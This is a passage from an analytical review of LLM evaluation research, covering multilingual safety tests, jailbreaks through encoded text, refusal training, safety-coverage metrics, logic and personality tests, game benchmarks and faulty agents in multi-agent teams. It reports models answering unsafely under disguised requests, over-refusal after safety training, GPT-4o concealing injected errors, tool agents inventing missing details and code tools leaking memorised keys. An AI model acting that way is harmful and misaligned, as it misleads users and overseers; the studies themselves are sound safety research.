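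The gap between languages remains despite this problem, because it also appears in the annotators' own labels. They labeled 2.3% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, compared with an average of 8.5% in seven other languages. For LLaMA-2, the figures were 16.0% and 31.2%. However, the check left out Bengali and Arabic, so the highest rates in the main results have the weakest support.

Professionals proofread the prompts but not the machine translations of the answers, which are a separate source of error. A clumsy translation could make a refusal look like agreement or a dangerous answer look harmless. The human checks probably could not detect such errors. The researchers recruited annotators for their English and do not mention other languages, so the annotators presumably read the same translations as ChatGPT and would have been misled in the same way. Having Bengali or Hindi speakers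 read the original answers would be a better check.

### A remedy, and newer models

To reduce unsafe answers, the researchers instructed ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. They tested this on three safety issues in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French, and the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. The effect was largest in Russian (13.0% to 2.7%) and smallest in Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%), the only one of the three worst languages in the trial. The small improvement in Japanese is discouraging for the other two, Bengali and Hindi. Wang and colleagues say the method is not enough to solve the problem.

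They also ran a small test of Claude 3 and an early version of Gemini on four issues in four languages. Claude 3's unsafe rate was 6.2% in English and between 15.5% and 18.5% in Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. Gemini's was 8.6% in English and between 13.5% and 15.3% in the other three languages. Bengali no longer stood out, but English was still clearly the safest. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since, so these results can't show how large the gap is in late 2026.

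### Training a model to stop partway through an answer

Safety training can also fail when a user disguises a request, a form of jailbreak. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) found that safety training in ordinary language did not carry over to encoded text, and that the stronger of two OpenAI models was often less safe. This is the best-known jailbreak study by people close to Lyu, but he is not an author. Its seven authors include his students Wenxuan Wang and Jen-tse Huang, his former group member Pinjia He, and researchers from Tencent.

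Six of the seven then worked on a defence with two new colleagues, again without Lyu. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, start from a weakness in the usual training examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal that nearly always comes in the opening words. A model trained on them learns to refuse only at the start of a response, so if an attacker gets it past the first sentence, it has not been trained to stop.

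Their method, decoupled refusal training, has two parts. In one, the researchers insert the beginning of a harmful answer between a request and the refusal. The model learns to produce the refusal from there, but it isn't trained to write the harmful text, which serves only as context. Each such example contains just one switch from harm to refusal.

The other part provides many more. The researchers take a complete harmful answer and train the model to begin a refusal at every position in it. A 200-word answer therefore gives roughly 200 examples of stopping, including some near the end.

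The researchers trained models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families and tested them against six kinds of attack. The trained models resisted much better than models with ordinary safety training, and better than GPT-4. They also turned down more harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. The method naturally carries this risk because a model that can refuse at any word has more chances to refuse wrongly.

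The idea suits disguised requests particularly well, because a model may not detect the harm in one until it has begun to answer, when it is too late for an ordinary refusal. But the model must still detect that what it is writing is harmful, and the XSafety results give reason to doubt that it can do so equally well in every language. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on XSafety prompts in five languages, but not in Bengali, Hindi or Japanese, the languages in which the earlier study found the most unsafe answers.

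### How much a test set covers

The number of prompts in XSafety, 2,800, does not show whether they test many different weaknesses or the same few repeatedly. Engineers call this the problem of test adequacy. The usual measure is how much code the tests run, but for small neural networks, researchers replaced it with a count of how many neurons the tests activate. Wei, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University (2026), who are not part of Lyu's group, argue in *RACC* that counting neurons works badly for testing the safety of language models, because most of the activity in a large model has nothing to do with safety.

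RACC measures a test set against a model's internal responses to harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues give the model 100 such prompts, the calibration set, and record the activity in its middle layers. They then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions in which that activity varies most, and treat each direction as a safety concept. Some are easy to interpret. The prompts that scored highest on one direction were about weapons, and those that scored highest on another were about self-harm.

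For any new prompt, the researchers can calculate how strongly it activates each direction. The simplest of their six coverage criteria is

coverage = (directions that at least one test prompt activates strongly) / (all directions).

One prompt about manipulating share prices activated 14 of the 64 directions, so it alone would give 22% coverage. Two more criteria measure which directions dominate the response to a prompt and how many levels of intensity the tests reach. The remaining three measure combinations of directions, such as the share of all pairs that at least one prompt activates together.

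A useful measure of coverage should rise when testers add new kinds of harmful prompt, and stay about the same when they add prompts that don't improve the test. Wei and colleagues tested this on three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using prompts from two safety benchmarks. The table gives the average change in coverage after each addition.

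| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Neuron coverage rose most when the researchers added harmless prompts, which makes it useless for this purpose. RACC was much more suitable. It also rose by 52% when a test set of fixed size drew on ten categories of harm instead of two, compared with 1% for neuron coverage.

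A more practical trial used each measure to pick out the useful half of a pool of prompts, where the other half were harmless or mere rewordings. Random selection would be 50% accurate. On SorryBench, RACC was 70% accurate and neuron coverage 25%.

The evidence that RACC favours successful jailbreaks is less consistent. For one of the three models, Vicuna, adding jailbreaks on SorryBench raised coverage by 7.63%, and adding ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. Harmless questions can also raise coverage. The prompt that added most to the pairs criterion was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

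A high score also depends on the contents of the calibration set. When the researchers calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and tested it with prompts from two others, coverage fell by 25%. Wei and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. It also means that if the calibration set omits a kind of harm, the tests can omit it too, with little or no effect on the score.

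MTTM and XSafety need only a model's answers, but RACC needs access to the model's internal activity, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial chatbots. Wei and colleagues tried RACC on models of up to 13 billion parameters and leave open whether it works on much larger ones.

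## Testing reasoning, personality and groups of agents

A test of formal logic, unlike a safety test, doesn't need a person or another model to judge each answer, because the laws of logic determine which conclusions follow. In *LogicAsker*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used those laws to write questions for language models. Lyu's group has also given models personality questionnaires, had them play economic games, and placed a faulty member in a team of them. In some of these studies, a good result is much harder to define. Lyu is the last author of all the group's studies in this section except the one on teams with a faulty member, where he is eighth of nine.

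### Questions with answers from logic

LogicAsker starts from 34 rules, one of which is that "A and B" means the same as "B and A". The software fills in A and B from lists of simple statements and produces a yes-no question whose correct answer is yes, such as whether "it is sunny and Linda is sad" follows from "Linda is sad and it is sunny". To make questions whose correct answer is no, the software negates the conclusion, swaps in an unrelated one, or uses a known fallacy. It can lengthen a question by replacing a premise with other premises that imply it. It marks the replies by searching them for words such as "yes" and "no".

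The rules expand to 208 skills when applied to statements about "all" or "some" things. The researchers asked six models 25 questions on each skill, or 5,200 in total. They then repeated the test with four worked examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or from each model's weakest skills. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model (mid-2024) | No examples | Random examples | Examples of weak skills |
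|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.1 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.2 | 23.6 | 18.0 |
| ChatGPT | 22.4 | 17.1 | 19.0 |

The paper's abstract gives much higher failure rates, from 29% to 90%. They come from a second round, in which each model answered 250 new questions on its ten worst of the 208 skills. Because the questions were new, the weaknesses are probably real. But the researchers chose those skills because the model had failed at them, so the higher rates don't show how often it fails at logic in general.

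GPT-4 was right only 60% of the time on one of the logical rules it handled worst. For example, if everyone who plays squash goes running, and someone plays squash or tennis, it does not follow that someone goes running, since that person may play only tennis.

Two annotators checked 520 of the questions and found 18 (3.5%) faulty, all because of bad grammar or ambiguity. GPT-4's overall failure rate was below 3.5%, so poor wording may explain some of its errors, but it can't explain a 40% failure rate on a single rule.

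The worked examples helped most models, but choosing them from a model's weak skills had mixed results. Random examples worked better for Llama 3 and ChatGPT, and both kinds made Mixtral worse.

The researchers also trained ChatGPT on 5,200 newly generated questions. Its accuracy on LogicAsker rose from 77.6% to 99.5%. On LogiQA, a separate test of reading and reasoning, it rose from 40.6% to 41.0%, or to 41.8% when the training covered only its weak skills. On LogiQA's 651 questions, these gains are about three and eight more right answers. Wan and colleagues take them as a sign that the training generalises, but gains this small could easily be chance, so they don't show whether ChatGPT learned logic or only the templates.

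FactChecker, from Wang's thesis, applies the same approach to facts, taking its expected answers from a database instead of deriving them from the laws of logic. Those answers can be wrong if the database contains errors or is out of date.

### Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires have no correct answers. In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined thirteen psychological questionnaires into a test called PsychoBench, covering personality, relationships, motivation and emotional abilities. They gave it to GPT-4, ChatGPT, the older text-davinci-003 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The models had to reply in numbers, and the researchers ran each questionnaire ten times with the questions shuffled. They compared the results with published scores from groups ranging in size from 151 people in Montreal to 19,120 across 25 countries and regions.

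One questionnaire has a "lying" scale, with questions such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" Hardly anyone can honestly say yes, so a high score suggests a person is trying to look good. GPT-4 averaged 18.0 out of 21, while people averaged about 7. Huang and colleagues call this a "hypocritical" disposition. But GPT-4 has no daily habits to lie about, and a model trained to favour good behaviour would give the same answers.

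PsychoBench also measures neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, in two ways, and the results for ChatGPT conflict. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, ChatGPT scored 2.3 out of 5, below the human average of 3.3. On the Eysenck questionnaire it scored 21.8 out of 24, far above the averages of 10.5 for men and 12.5 for women. The researchers describe the two scales as overlapping. If both measured a trait that ChatGPT had, their results should roughly agree.

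Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such scores may not measure human traits in a model. They compare testing a model this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists select and score questions by studying how people answer them, so the scoring may not work for a system that produces its answers differently.

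The argument can be put more exactly. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to question *i* as

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ,

where *ξ* is the trait, such as extraversion, *α*ᵢ is a baseline for the question, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the trait affects the answer, and *ε*ᵢ is noise. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if members of two groups with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer. Suppose that liking parties goes with extraversion in people but that *λ*ᵢ for that question is zero in models. A model's answer about parties would then say nothing about its extraversion.

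Scores that look human are weak evidence too. Many questionnaires reverse some statements, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. If half are reversed and a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything, its reversed answers count as 2 and its average is 3. That falls within the range of human averages on the Big Five traits in one reference sample, which ran from 2.89 to 3.66.

Huang and colleagues tried to show that the scores relate to behaviour. They told GPT-3.5 to play an ordinary person, a hero, a psychopath or a liar, and compared its questionnaire scores with its answers to other tests. The psychopath and liar roles raised its scores for "dark" traits and produced more unsafe answers. An instruction can therefore change both the scores and the answers, but the experiment doesn't show that the scores of a model without a role predict its behaviour.

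### Stable answers and actual behaviour

The group checked separately whether a model's answers stay the same when the prompt changes. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. They combined five sets of instructions, five wordings of the questions, ten languages, five ways of labelling the choices and two orders of choices, which makes

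5 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 2,500

versions for each model. GPT-3.5's answers clustered closely, with only 77 outliers (3.1%). Nearly all of these came from Arabic or Chinese versions with numbered choices in descending order. Repeated tests from September 2023 to January 2024 gave similar results. The abstract describes the models as consistent, though the conclusion names only the first three.

"Reliability" here means, as it does in psychology, that a test gives consistent results. The researchers base their claim of reliability on the finding that GPT-3.5's scores varied less than those of a human sample (standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 against 0.7 to 0.9). But the human figures measure differences between people, so the better comparison for a single model tested repeatedly would be one person who takes the test many times.

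Even perfect consistency would not show that the questionnaire measures personality, since a program that always chooses "agree" is perfectly consistent. A chatbot that has learned to describe itself as calm and helpful may do so in every language and still behave differently when given a task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to later work.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. To rule out the explanation that any mismatch arises because human traits don't suit models, he wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing too much. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, and the answers formed five stable traits. The models then responded to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people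 rated a sample of the responses for the same traits.

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Human raters and AI judges agreed much better, at 0.51. Verbosity was the only trait for which self-descriptions had a noticeable link to human ratings (0.40), and even that was uncertain. For guardedness, the trait humans rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. With 25 models, the study can't rule out a weak relation for any single trait, but it is strong evidence against relying on self-description in general.

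These results also suggest that developing tests specifically for AI, as Sühr and colleagues propose, may not be enough. Contreras did this and the gap remained, so at least part of the problem is asking a model about itself. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the human questionnaires. Across 50 models and 45 such questionnaires, a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models' scores, which is surprising if the questionnaires measure many separate traits.

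The same doubt applies to EmotionBench, which the group introduced in *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (2023). According to *Shachi* (2025), a paper that reproduced part of the test, a model fills in an emotion questionnaire before and after reading about a situation meant to provoke one of eight emotions, such as anger or guilt.

Human questionnaires are easier to defend when the model is supposed to imitate a person. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that researchers should measure such an imitation exactly as they would measure people. This seems right, because the human scores serve as a target and researchers don't have to assume that the model has a personality of its own. ECHO, the test in *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (2024), instead uses a form of Turing test in which human evaluators judge imitations of ten real people. GPT-4 imitated them better than GPT-3.5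 did.

### What counts as playing well

The group introduced GAMA-Bench in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Ten copies of a model play eight games against one another, six of them lasting twenty rounds. Scores run from 0 to 100, and most measure how close the play comes to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

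In the public goods game, each player has 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the ten players. A player who puts in one token gets back 0.2 tokens, so the equilibrium is to contribute nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 40 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

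GAMA-Bench gives full marks for contributing nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100, and the latest of three GPT-3.5 versions scored 38.9. If the score falls in proportion to the contribution, each GPT-3.5 player contributed about 12 tokens and ended a round with about 32, while each Gemini player ended with 20. Gemini's play may suit someone who wants a model to compete with rivals, but the same play would be a poor choice for a team of agents with a shared budget.

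GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts even when the researchers changed the rules so that contributions returned nothing. This suggests that it did not understand the game, so the low score may not be a sign of goodwill.

The Diner's Dilemma has a similar problem. Ten diners split the bill equally, and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. With the paper's prices, each diner comes out 5 points ahead if all choose the cheap dish and breaks even if all choose the expensive one. Huang and colleagues write that the game tests "the capacity to establish sustained cooperation", but they award points for choosing the expensive dish. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.9 because its copies nearly always chose the cheap dish. Telling GPT-3.5 to think step by step raised its score by 78.5 points, which means its copies cooperated far less.

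The auction score looks wrong even by the equilibrium standard. It rises as players bid further below what the item is worth to them. But in standard auction theory, a bidder facing nine others should bid 90% of the item's value if the values are spread evenly. If the score is the percentage by which a player underbids, an ideal player would get only 10 out of 100. The highest score, 37.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, would then reflect bids that were much too low.

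Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score of the thirteen models, 69.8, followed by GPT-4o with 66.7 and Llama 3.1 70B with 65.9. These averages mix skill with a preference for selfish play, so the results for individual games are more useful. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, and selfishness doesn't affect the result. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.4 on this game and GPT-3.5 scored 63.4.

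Even there, the best choice depends on the opponents. People in earlier experiments chose about 36 on average, so the winning number among them would be about 24. All thirteen models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores can't be applied to the models of late 2026.

### Putting a faulty agent into a team

Fault injection avoids part of the scoring problem, because researchers can compare a system with itself before and after they introduce a fault. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to six systems in which several language-model agents share a task. The agents wrote code, solved mathematical puzzles, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better. The researchers ran the systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and made one agent faulty at a time, without telling the others.

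The researchers created faults in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it still does its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages, by default putting errors into 20% of the lines of every message. AutoInject lets the researchers control exactly how many errors there are and of what type.

| Team structure | How the agents communicate | Systems | Average loss of performance |
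|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others that talk among themselves | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

The order of the three structures was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The exact losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion reports losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two kinds of fault, which can't average to 5.5%.

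Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams, but redundancy may matter more than hierarchy. In MAD, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. Self-collaboration relies on one agent to write all the code, and if that agent is faulty, there is no second version to compare its code with.

The main experiment also did not corrupt the agents that make the final decision. In MAD, the faulty agent was always a debater, never the judge. Performance fell further when the researchers corrupted the agents that give instructions in Camel and MetaGPT than when they corrupted the agents that carry them out. A hierarchical team with a faulty judge might therefore do badly.

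Coding had the largest average loss, at 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. Errors of meaning, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, did more damage than syntax errors, which the other agents could spot more easily. In one example, a comment that a bug had been corrected led all six systems to accept faulty code.

The average loss from AutoTransform was also larger with the stronger model, at 18.2% for GPT-4o compared with 11.4% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to hide its mistakes. Injected errors occasionally helped, because an obvious mistake could prompt another agent to ask for a correction, and the faulty agent would then fix an older mistake as well.

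The researchers tried two defences. The Challenger adds an instruction for each agent to question the work it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that checks and corrects every message. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that Self-collaboration solved.

| Defence | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
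| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The abstract says that the defences recovered up to 96.4% of the loss. That figure is for both defences against AutoTransform in this one system:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) ≈ 0.964.

Against AutoInject, the same calculation gives 93%, and either defence alone recovered most of the loss. These are impressive results for such simple changes, but the researchers tested the defences only on coding, in one linear and one flat system, and always with an Inspector that worked properly.

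### Unclear requests and leaked passwords

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that when a user's request left out a necessary detail, models that use outside tools tended to make one up instead of asking. Yizhan Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, found that code completion tools can memorise passwords and access keys that programmers have left in public code, and later reproduce them for other people.
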